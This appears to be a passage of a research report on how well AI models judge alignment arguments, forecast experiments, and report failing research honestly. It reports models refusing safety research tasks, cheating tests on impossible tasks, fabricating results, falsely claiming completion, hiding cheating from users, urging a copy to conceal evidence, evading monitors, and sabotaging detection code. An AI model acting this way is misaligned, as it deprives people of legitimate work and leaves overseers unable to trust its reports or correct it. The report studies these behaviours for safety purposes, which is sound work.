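The companies' figures and the two rejections can both be accurate. Much of AI development consists of making code run faster or raising a known score, and agents are good at this. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research instead. Kanke reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence in a 2026 risk assessment that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

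The two headline figures also cover AI research in general, with no separate number for safety. The share of Anthropic's work that Claude leads could grow just because the company has more tasks with clear tests for it. To learn whether Claude's research judgement had improved, someone would have to check its work on projects without such tests.

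## How good is models' judgement about alignment when no experiment settles the matter?

Researchers have to rely on argument alone for some questions in alignment research, such as how a superintelligent system that wanted to escape would behave while people were testing it. Carlsmith worries most about this kind of conceptual work.

In safety research, conceptual reasoning includes stating a threat model (an account of how a system could cause harm), finding gaps in an argument that a model is safe, working out what an idealised agent would do, and explaining what results on current models imply for stronger ones.

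### An invented example

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 fake opportunities to copy itself to an outside server, and the model takes none. The developer asks a second model what this shows. It replies that if the first model took such opportunities more than 0.3% of the time, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no attempts in 1,000 tests. It concludes that the first model would very probably take fewer than three in every thousand real opportunities.

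The arithmetic is right, but the answer assumes that the first model cannot tell a fake opportunity from a real one. If the first model is scheming and can tell the difference, it will decline all 1,000, just as a harmless model would. By Bayes' rule,

odds of scheming after the tests = odds before × P(no attempts if scheming) / P(no attempts if harmless)

For this kind of schemer both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. The tests are still good evidence against a model that misbehaves carelessly, but they provide no evidence about one that recognises tests.

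To give a better answer, the second model needed to think of this threat, work out what such an agent would do in a test, and notice that the statistics depended on ruling it out. It should also have mentioned that a stronger model would probably be better at recognising tests. A person who checked the second model's calculation would find no mistake. The developer could run experiments on how well the first model recognises tests, but only after someone had spotted the assumption.

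### Decision problems with known answers

Working out what an idealised agent would do is the easiest of these skills to test, because decision theory sometimes gives a definite answer. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents will do. AI systems could face such problems often, because a developer can run many copies of a model and test one to predict what the others will do.

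In Newcomb's problem itself, a player may take a closed box, or take both the closed box and a clear box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that one, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Two theories disagree about what to do:

- Evidential decision theory favours the option that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average, while taking both is worth $11,000.
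- Causal decision theory favours the option with the best effects. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both boxes always gains an extra $1,000.

Experts still disagree about what the player should do, so that question has no correct answer, unlike the question of what either theory recommends.

According to Epoch AI, the current version of the dataset, DTBench, has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers and 130 questions about attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions, and the best possible score is close to 100%. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly.

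This score is strong evidence that the best models can work out what a stated theory implies. Newer models may have learned from the first version of the questions, which dates from 2024, or from discussion of it. But copying answers to a few well-known problems would not easily explain a score this high.

The test can only cover cases where experts agree on what a theory implies. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* explains that it is hard to construct cases where everyone would agree that two of the newer theories, functional decision theory and an "updateless" form of evidential decision theory, give different answers. The dataset is therefore unlikely to cover that distinction, even though these disputed cases are the ones where alignment theorists who work on such theories need help.

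*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* recounts a 2024 study in which models that scored better on the capability questions were also more likely to take one box on the attitude questions. Agreement among better reasoners may be evidence that an answer is right, but one reason for caution is that training can change the answers models give. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes training Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning on twin prisoner's dilemmas, in which a player must choose whether to cooperate with a copy of itself. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, and its answers to abstract questions shifted too.

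So practice at a game can change a model's opinion on a philosophical question without anyone offering it a better argument. The same note reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples. These 200 samples are weaker evidence of consensus than they look, because they amount to two opinions at most, and fewer if the models learned theirs from similar text.

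### Judging other people's arguments

Most conceptual questions have no known answer, so Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, test whether models can judge arguments. People who disagree about whether a moral theory is true can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good. The dataset, LMCA, contains short texts that take a position, along with critiques of those texts. Its topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as how central its target is to the position, how successfully it attacks that target, and how good it is overall.

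One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the argument's first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which says that all her beliefs are true and so endorses her moral beliefs too. A critique that made this point got ratings of 0.95 to 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the bad critique 0.9. It relied on the general rule that arguments of this kind usually hide a moral claim somewhere, and accepted the first location suggested.

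Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Showing the model worked examples made it reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these failures.

Cooper and colleagues compared models on pairs of critiques of the same position. If a model ranks a pair as the expert did, its error is zero. If it reverses them, its error is the difference between the expert's two ratings, so ranking a terrible critique above a good one produces a larger error than reversing two of similar quality.

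| Judge | Average ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

GPT-3.5 was barely better than random guessing, while GPT-5's error was a little under half that of random guessing. On a second measure, which compares the ratings themselves, experts were still closer to one another than GPT-5 was to them. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Emery Cooper's by an average of 0.139 on the critiques both had rated, and GPT-5's differed from hers by 0.208. For two other experts, GPT-5 was also further off, but by a smaller margin.

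Longer reasoning made little difference. When Claude Opus 4.1 reasoned before answering, its ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If they are right, there is less reason to hope that training on checkable tasks will produce good judgement, but the comparison covers only models from 2025 or earlier.

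### Scores in 2026

Models have improved since then. LMCA has grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. According to Epoch AI, LMCA's headline score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts' own ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score about 85.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines this score (60%) with DTBench (20%) and a test of consistency called ACCoRD (20%). ACCoRD collects related judgements from separate copies of a model and checks whether they fit together. For example, a model should never rate "this system is scheming and knows it is being tested" as more likely than "this system is scheming". Inconsistent judgements are good evidence that something is wrong with a model's reasoning, but a model can also be consistently wrong, so consistency is only weak evidence that its reasoning is right.

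In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, and Cooper and colleagues estimate the ceiling at about 91. If Opus 5 does about as well as Fable 5 on the decision problems, the gap is larger on the other two tests, which are harder. It would average roughly 68 on them, against a combined ceiling of about 89. Scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024 with no sign of slowing, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may already have closed part of the gap.

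Models with greater general ability do not always have better conceptual judgement. Claude Fable 5 is Anthropic's strongest model on many other benchmarks but scores below Opus 5 here, even though Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable refused.

### What agreement with the experts is worth

A model could do well on LMCA without understanding the arguments. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could score well just by recognising the style of each group. The human raters could not see who had written each critique, but they could often tell. The dataset also includes critiques picked because the best model judges disagreed about them, which makes it harder for models than an ordinary sample. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the scores could be too high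 or too low.

The experts are also a small group. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and most of the second opinions came from colleagues on or close to the project. To see how subjective the ratings were, four to six people independently rated 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They resolved the vast majority of their large disagreements, leaving three. They largely agreed on how strong one critique was even though they disagreed about its conclusion. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect more than personal taste, but much weaker evidence that the group has no shared blind spots.

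*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used part of LMCA to check whether its training had affected a model's judgement. The prompt behind the original LMCA scores was not public, so the researchers had to write their own, and their absolute scores are not comparable with the published ones.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that LMCA gives the model a finished critique to rate. In the example of the 1,000 tests, the second model was not given the objection, and a model that would have rated the objection highly might still never have thought of it. Cooper and colleagues have a way to test this, but the index does not yet include it. One model writes a new critique, and another rates it after seeing rated examples. The reviewing subagent in the shadow evaluations did find serious objections by itself, but in only two papers, both bad.

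LMCA covers many topics, and most of its positions are much shorter than a real argument that a model is safe, which may run to hundreds of pages and combine many kinds of evidence. The skills that matter most here are finding a missing threat model and judging what a result implies for a stronger system, and there is very little measurement of either.

### Predicting how experiments will turn out

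Another way to measure research judgement is to ask for a prediction before an experiment and then compare it with the result. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of research ideas, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, and human annotators checked all 1,585 test pairs.

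The main danger was that a model might already have seen the results. At least one idea in each test pair came from a paper published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. The descriptions left out the results, and a search tool for related work could retrieve only earlier papers. Wen and colleagues also asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted the answer as wrong unless the model chose the same idea both times.

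They then trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs and compared it with 25 researchers in natural language processing. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each.

| Forecaster | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without the extra training | All 1,585 pairs | 51.9% |
| Trained system | All 1,585 pairs | 77.0% |
| Trained system | 45 language-processing pairs | 64.4% |
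| Majority vote of five researchers | The same 45 pairs | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic | The same 45 pairs | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

The 77% is impressive and comes from a large sample. The comparison with people is less certain, because the system and the majority vote differed by seven correct answers on 45 pairs. The best-researcher figure also somewhat overstates how well people forecast, since Wen and colleagues chose each topic's best forecaster after seeing the results.

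Wen and colleagues conclude that ordinary models, including OpenAI's o3, were no better than random guessing. This may slightly understate the models' ability. An answer counted as correct only if it was right in both orderings, which independent random guesses would achieve a quarter of the time, so a score of 51.9% could include some real skill. In Kanke's 2026 study, agents without special training beat a simple base rate when forecasting their own experiments.

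The unpublished ideas protect best against leakage, because neither the ideas nor their results had appeared online. Human researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. But coin tosses would match or beat the score of 21 correct answers out of 33 about one time in twelve. Each pair also compared a new idea with an existing baseline, so if most new ideas failed, a forecaster could do well by always choosing the baseline.

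### Length, fame and other shortcuts

Wen and colleagues tested carefully whether the system relied on superficial features. They added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, which had little effect on its choices. The system was no more accurate when the newer idea won than when the older one did, which matters because papers usually report that their own new method wins. It was slightly more likely to pick longer and more complicated ideas.

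Wen and colleagues also had a language model suggest hundreds of other features that might influence the system, such as mathematical complexity, and kept 289 for testing. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. So the system probably used some of these features, or others correlated with them, but it often picked the winner despite them. Wen and colleagues do not rule out other shortcuts.

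These tests are reassuring about one forecasting system in 2025. They don't show how much length or a famous author would sway a current model judging a safety argument, where no later result would reveal the bias.

### What forecasting leaves out

A good forecaster could save a great deal of computing by letting an automated alignment researcher with 100 candidate methods try the most promising ones first. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models to make such forecasts. The skill seems to come from patterns across many published results, since the extra training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy far more than that of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, which improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

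However, the system cannot explain its forecasts. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell to 48%. They suspect the reasoning it learned from was poor, because the model had generated that reasoning when its forecasts were still close to guesses. A forecast without reasons is enough for deciding which experiment to run next. But a researcher who wants to know whether a result will hold for a stronger model needs the reasons, because past results may not be a good guide to how that model behaves.

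Forecasting benchmark results also doesn't require judging whether the benchmark measures the right thing. In the invented example, a good forecaster might have correctly predicted that the model would pass all 1,000 tests. This would have shown an understanding of the model's behaviour, but it wouldn't have helped the forecaster notice that a schemer would pass too. Choosing the better of two methods is a separate skill from judging whether either one addresses the problem.

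### What researchers say from experience

Because there are so few measurements, researchers' own accounts are useful, although they are anecdotes from people with particular ways of working. Abram Demski, who works on mathematical and philosophical questions about AI safety, complained in 2024 that language models were far less useful to him for that work than for programming. He could get bad code fixed by repeatedly pointing out the problems until it worked. In conversations about theory, the models mostly agreed with him and repeated his points, and when they attempted an argument, it was usually wrong.

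Demski mostly used versions of Claude that are now very old. He also suggested that models helped him more with programming because they tend to help beginners more than experts, and he may have been a worse programmer than safety researcher. This seems plausible as part of the explanation, and it would apply to many experts who say models are good at everything except their own speciality.

A 2026 forum question, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, asked whether things had changed. Agent foundations is the attempt to define agents, goals and optimisation precisely, in the hope of later designing systems that stay safe as they become more capable. One researcher replied that a colleague tries to hand work to a model at least once a day. According to the reply, the models were useful for finding known facts, writing code for simple tests and occasionally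 completing a technically dense proof whose idea was simple. For anything new they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

This is consistent with the mathematical results. *Agent foundations* points out that mathematics does not require axioms or theorems to reflect anything in reality. But a theory of agents must describe real agents, so a model can be excellent at proving theorems and still be little help in deciding which definitions to start from.

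LMCA describes a somewhat more controlled attempt to use models for conceptual work. Before the group discussion of the 52 critiques, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings with the best model judges' assessments in front of her. Her impression was that they helped very little compared with simply looking again. The best of those judges was GPT-5, which is now more than a year old.

When someone asked whether Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol were any better at new theory, the researcher who had replied to the forum question said it was too early to tell, though both were clearly better at the things their predecessors already did fairly well. The person asking had noticed no significant difference, but admitted to having become lazy about testing. Experts who have found models useless several times may well stop trying them, in which case they would be slow to report an improvement.

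## Do models report honestly on research that is going badly?

When an experiment succeeds, a model that has learned to tell the truth and a model that has learned to announce success will write much the same report, so good conduct on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that a model is honest. Their reports differ when the work fails. Much safety research does fail, and some of its problems may have no solution, so anyone relying on a model needs to know whether it stays honest in those cases.

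### Five kinds of false success

Suppose a developer asks an agent to build a lie detector for long conversations, and nothing the agent tries works. Its report could still describe a success, in at least five ways:

| What happened | What the report would contain |
|---|---|
| Honest error | A high accuracy that comes from a bug the agent did not notice |
| Overselling | True results for short conversations, and a claim that the detector works in general |
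| Fabrication | Plausible numbers from a test that never ran |
| Reward hacking | A real high score, from a detector that exploits a quirk of the test |
| Sabotage | Ordinary-looking results for a detector that the agent deliberately built to miss certain lies |

Careful reading is often enough to catch overselling, because the results don't support the conclusion. Fabrication shows up in the logs, which have no record of the test. A reward hack can leave complete logs and accurate numbers, so exposing it may require a new test. A capable saboteur might plan for that test too.

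It is often hard to tell which of these has happened, as when Claude Fable 5 incorrectly reported in Lee and colleagues' study that all its experiments were complete. Reward hacking doesn't imply scheming either. Bowkis and colleagues don't count an agent as scheming if it cheats occasionally but has no hidden objective, and they argue that research by such agents could still mislead people badly enough to cause a catastrophe.

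### Impossible tasks

The most direct test of whether a model reports failure honestly is a task with no honest solution, where the right response is to say so. Anthropic gives its models such coding problems and counts how often they try to cheat the tests that check their code. Bowkis and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. Telling it not to cheat reduced this to 12.5%, according to Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. *Reward Hacking* summarises the results for two other models, which also faced impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen.

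| Model | Impossible task | Cheated by default | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Coding | 45.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The coding figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that each is based on about 40 attempts. If so, Mythos Preview's lead over the other two models without the instruction is only three attempts and could easily be chance. Opus 4.7's drop from 18 attempts to five with the instruction is almost certainly a real effect. Opus 4.7 can evidently recognise much of its own cheating as cheating, since it mostly stopped when told to. But the instruction did not reduce Opus 4.6's cheating at computer use, so a developer can't rely on the same wording to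 work for every model and task.

A model that fails at a task may also claim to have finished it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that examines models for scheming. GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI does not give the number of samples. The newest model lied most often, so honesty did not improve with ability in this test.

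Apollo also ran other tests for covert action, in which a model misrepresents or hides something that its users or developers would consider important. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on any of these tests. It was therefore dishonest only on the task it could not finish, as one would expect from a model that has learned to claim success.

Newer models may be more honest. GPT-6 Astra met nearly all of Lee and colleagues' integrity conditions, but it marked its own work, and the problems were hard rather than impossible.

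### Invented results

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet carry out the experiments for ten machine learning projects, most of them on trustworthy AI. In eight of the ten, the agent reported results based on invented or placeholder data. This often happened after a program crashed or required software was missing. The agent generated plausible numbers and carried on without reporting the failure, even when explicitly told not to fabricate results.

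Ten projects is a small sample and the model dates from early 2025, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to current models. How the fabrication was detected is more informative. Human reviewers, who mostly read the papers, noticed some implausible numbers, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling that should have been close to 0.5. Reviewers who saw only the paper would probably have accepted a more plausible invented score, such as 0.51. AI judges that could also inspect the code and logs found more cases.

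Models also invent results in ordinary use, though much less often. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test in which OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol real coding tasks from its own employees. In about 0.25% of them, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include making up research results and uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. An employee who gave the model 20 tasks a day would see such an action about once every four working weeks. Forkast reports a case from OpenAI's system card in which the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

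### Cheating by automated alignment researchers

In both studies that gave AARs scored alignment problems, some AARs cheated. Wen and colleagues, who ran the weak-to-strong study, do not say how often this happened, but they describe several methods. AARs exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept only their luckiest runs, extracted test answers through the scoring service, and got the right answers without using the weak teacher.

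None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they closed one loophole, the AARs found others. Limiting how often an AAR could ask for a score helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten requests in hundreds of hours of work. On mathematics and code, the AARs found so many ways around the intended problem that Wen and colleagues excluded both from the search and used them only to test finished methods.

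Some of these shortcuts also passed a test meant to catch them. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited accidental patterns still scored well on harder or differently sourced problems, because those problems contained the same patterns. A good score on unfamiliar data is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a method doesn't rely on shortcuts, unless the data come from an entirely different source.

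Chen and colleagues, who used AARs to fix ten alignment failures, took more precautions. A monitor checked for forbidden data and compared each AAR's code with its written description of the method. It rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the description left out anything needed to reproduce the work. After each run, another monitor searched the AARs' logs and reasoning for cheating.

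The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the AAR had run the same method again in the hope of a higher score, which one AAR described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the AAR tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. Some methods fall into more than one of these categories, so between 13 and 18, about 1% of all methods, involved something worse than a re-run. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the study reported.

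This result is fairly reassuring for a long search under pressure to raise a score. Re-running an experiment until it comes out well is also a known problem among human researchers. But the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the AARs, so it may have applied the same standards of acceptable conduct. Chen and colleagues add that their AARs were not trying hard to avoid detection. The 2.4% is probably a decent estimate of open cheating, but a much poorer estimate of cheating that an AAR took care to hide.

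### Why the rates are not comparable

| Behaviour | Model | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported invented or placeholder results | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 10 research projects |
| Tried to cheat the tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | Attempts at impossible coding tasks |
| Falsely claimed to have finished | GPT-5.5 | 29% | Samples of an impossible programming task |
| Cheated in a search for methods | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 1,601 methods |
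| Did something a user would strongly object to | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.25% | Coding tasks from OpenAI staff |

The rates in this table would differ greatly even if all five models had exactly the same character, because the tasks were different. On an impossible task, a model can only admit failure, give up quietly or cheat. An AAR could nearly always make some honest progress, and so could a model working on an employee's ordinary coding task. The table therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is about a twentieth as dishonest as Opus 4.7.

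The studies also count different things, such as attempts to cheat and false claims of completion. A model can cheat without lying if it discloses the shortcut, and it can lie about finishing a task without having touched the tests. A rate per project will also be higher than a rate per step, because a project has many steps at which something can go wrong. If a model invented a result at 2% of steps, and the steps were independent, about 64% of 50-step projects would contain at least one invented result.

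Comparisons within one study are more informative. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding tasks but only 13.3% of impossible computer tasks, and a single instruction cut Opus 4.7's rate by nearly three quarters. Since a model's rate can depend this much on the task and the prompt, none of these figures can be used to estimate how often a model would misreport safety research. The evidence does support the weaker conclusion that a model can cheat rarely on ordinary work but often on work that cannot succeed.

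### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time horizon

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. A common measure is METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

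METR uses over 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and about a day. It fits a curve to the results, which has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. A task of length h has a success probability of exactly one half.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

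| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator ignores those five tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so whether these tasks fall within the model's time horizon depends on the scoring rule. Once the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the evaluator also has to extrapolate far past them. A time horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, far longer than any task in the set takes a person.

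The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful for someone delegating work, because a task that a model cheated on remains undone. But it may underestimate ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

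METR saw the openness of the misbehaviour as a good sign, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches this kind of cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR would be more worried by a successor that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This position is sensible, but it means that neither a high nor a low rate of observed cheating would fully reassure outsiders. METR also notes that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, although METR did not change any conclusions as a result.

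Some of the misbehaviour was concealed. Forkast reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or omitted its cheating in summaries for users, while calling the same actions cheating in its private reasoning. A researcher who read only those summaries could have missed the cheating. METR mentions an incident in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These cases are hard to explain as honest errors.

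OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 is more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) gives evidence that a model that learns to cheat on coding tests can become misaligned in other ways too. The researchers taught a model about some ways of cheating, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also became worse on every test of misalignment they gave it, although they had not trained it to be misaligned.

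In one test involving safety research, the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. It also reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals.

Ordinary safety training only partly corrected the misalignment. The model behaved well in conversations like the ones in that training but remained misaligned when working as an agent. Its good conduct in ordinary chat failed to generalise to the kind of work a safety researcher does.

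Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which Anthropic calls inoculation prompting, worked much better. The model still learned to cheat, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to see itself as a system that breaks rules, and permission avoids this. Preventing the cheating altogether also worked, as did safety training on more varied situations.

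The researchers deliberately taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating was possible, so the 12% does not describe any released model. It does show that the spread can happen in realistic training. Wen and colleagues suggest using AARs' logs as training data for future AARs. If some high-scoring runs had cheated undetected, a developer who rewarded the next generation for imitating them could accidentally cause the same kind of spread.

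### Sabotage and refusal

Tests on released models have found much less deliberate sabotage. In a case study by the UK AI Security Institute, four leading models worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI company, where their tasks included safety research. The institute found no confirmed instance of sabotage. This is good evidence that the models do not routinely sabotage safety work, although it covers only the situations the institute simulated.

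Apollo's results for GPT-5.5 were also largely reassuring. Earlier OpenAI models had sometimes deliberately underperformed when a good score would have had consequences they might want to avoid. GPT-5.5 was the first not to do so in any of Apollo's tests for this. However, 52% of samples in one related test showed clear signs that the model suspected it was being evaluated, which makes the finding weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

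Apollo also measured how well models can sabotage when they try to. GPT-5.5 scored an average of 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for the strongest earlier versions tested, and it beat the human baseline on every hard task that had one. As this ability grows, safety depends more on the model's unwillingness to use it.

According to Forkast, when GPT-5.6 Sol actively continued with sabotage in the institute's tests, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it 76% of the time. This figure covers only the cases in which Sol continued with sabotage, so if Sol had done so in 5% of runs, undisclosed sabotage would have affected about 4% of all runs. The institute also saw signs that Sol anticipated monitoring and took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid it.

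Refusal has been a more common obstacle than sabotage. In the institute's case study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often declined safety research tasks. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help with 88% of simulated safety research tasks and Opus 4.7 with 33%. A refusal wastes time but is honest, because the researcher knows the work has not been done. The drop between the two Opus models suggests that developers can prevent many refusals.

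Models sometimes alter evidence instead of refusing to handle it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) asked models to summarise documents that presented a claim as the finding of a large study. Each of the 940 documents had one version with a claim that the models believe and another with a claim that they don't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99% of the versions with believed claims, but only 66.7% of the others. On topics related to safety or social bias, most of its failures were open refusals, and it silently reversed the claim in 1.3% of cases.

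Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, silently reversed 46.9% of the claims on those topics after training on people's preferences between responses, up from 6.2% before that stage. Many of the claims were false, so some suspicion was reasonable, but a model can report a claim accurately and add that it disagrees. Safety researchers need to do the same with results that contradict their expectations. If a model silently changed such results, its literature review would reflect its own opinions instead of what the studies had found.

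OpenAI also found little severe misbehaviour when it had GPT-5.5 continue real internal coding sessions from partway through. A monitoring model graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It gave a 3 to only 0.01% of the continuations, the same share as for GPT-5.4, and a 4 to none. Low-level misbehaviour was more common than with GPT-5.4, and included cases in which GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own.

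The monitor's ability to generalise limits what this result can rule out. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as grade 3, it gave the right grade or higher 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed the description of each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a type that nobody had thought of. The monitor still gave 95% of the grade 3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Human reviewers at OpenAI mainly read transcripts graded 3 or 4, so they would have missed most of the cases it graded below 3.

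## Could a body of AI-written safety research be wrong without anyone noticing?

Even if monitors caught every dishonest agent, research by honest agents could still be badly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a developer could conclude from a large body of such research that a new model is safe, and deploy a dangerous one. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but the new model might be, and the developer needs the research to find out whether it is.

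Bowkis and colleagues set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Scheming agents could sabotage the research, or honest agents could fail to find a way to align the new model. A developer whose agents find nothing at least knows that the problem is unsolved and can hold the model back, whereas one misled by undetected errors believes it is solved.

The argument has five premises:

1. Researchers cannot directly measure whether an advanced model is aligned, so they rely on stand-ins.
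2. Judging what the stand-ins imply is a hard-to-supervise task.
3. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
4. AI-written studies share weaknesses, so many of them can be wrong for the same reason.
5. A wrong verdict may lead to a deployment that nobody can undo.

### The overall safety assessment

At each step, the plan depends on a calibrated overall safety assessment of the new model. If assessors gave many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred of those models should actually be scheming. Nobody will have hundreds of models to check, so people also have to judge the calibration by argument. If the new model will also do safety research, assessors must estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next model.

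Bowkis and colleagues use the term "assessment" broadly. An assessment could be a structured argument, a risk report or one person's judgement. They even count a survey of a company's research staff as an implicit assessment.

At first, people would decide how far a result applies outside the experiment, whether a method improved the model or only its score, and whether the tests covered enough situations. As agents took over these decisions, they would also start inventing the measures. In the weak-to-strong study, people chose PGR as the measure and the agents tried to raise it. If an agent designs a measure with a subtle flaw, the flaw will affect every later study that tries to raise scores on that measure.

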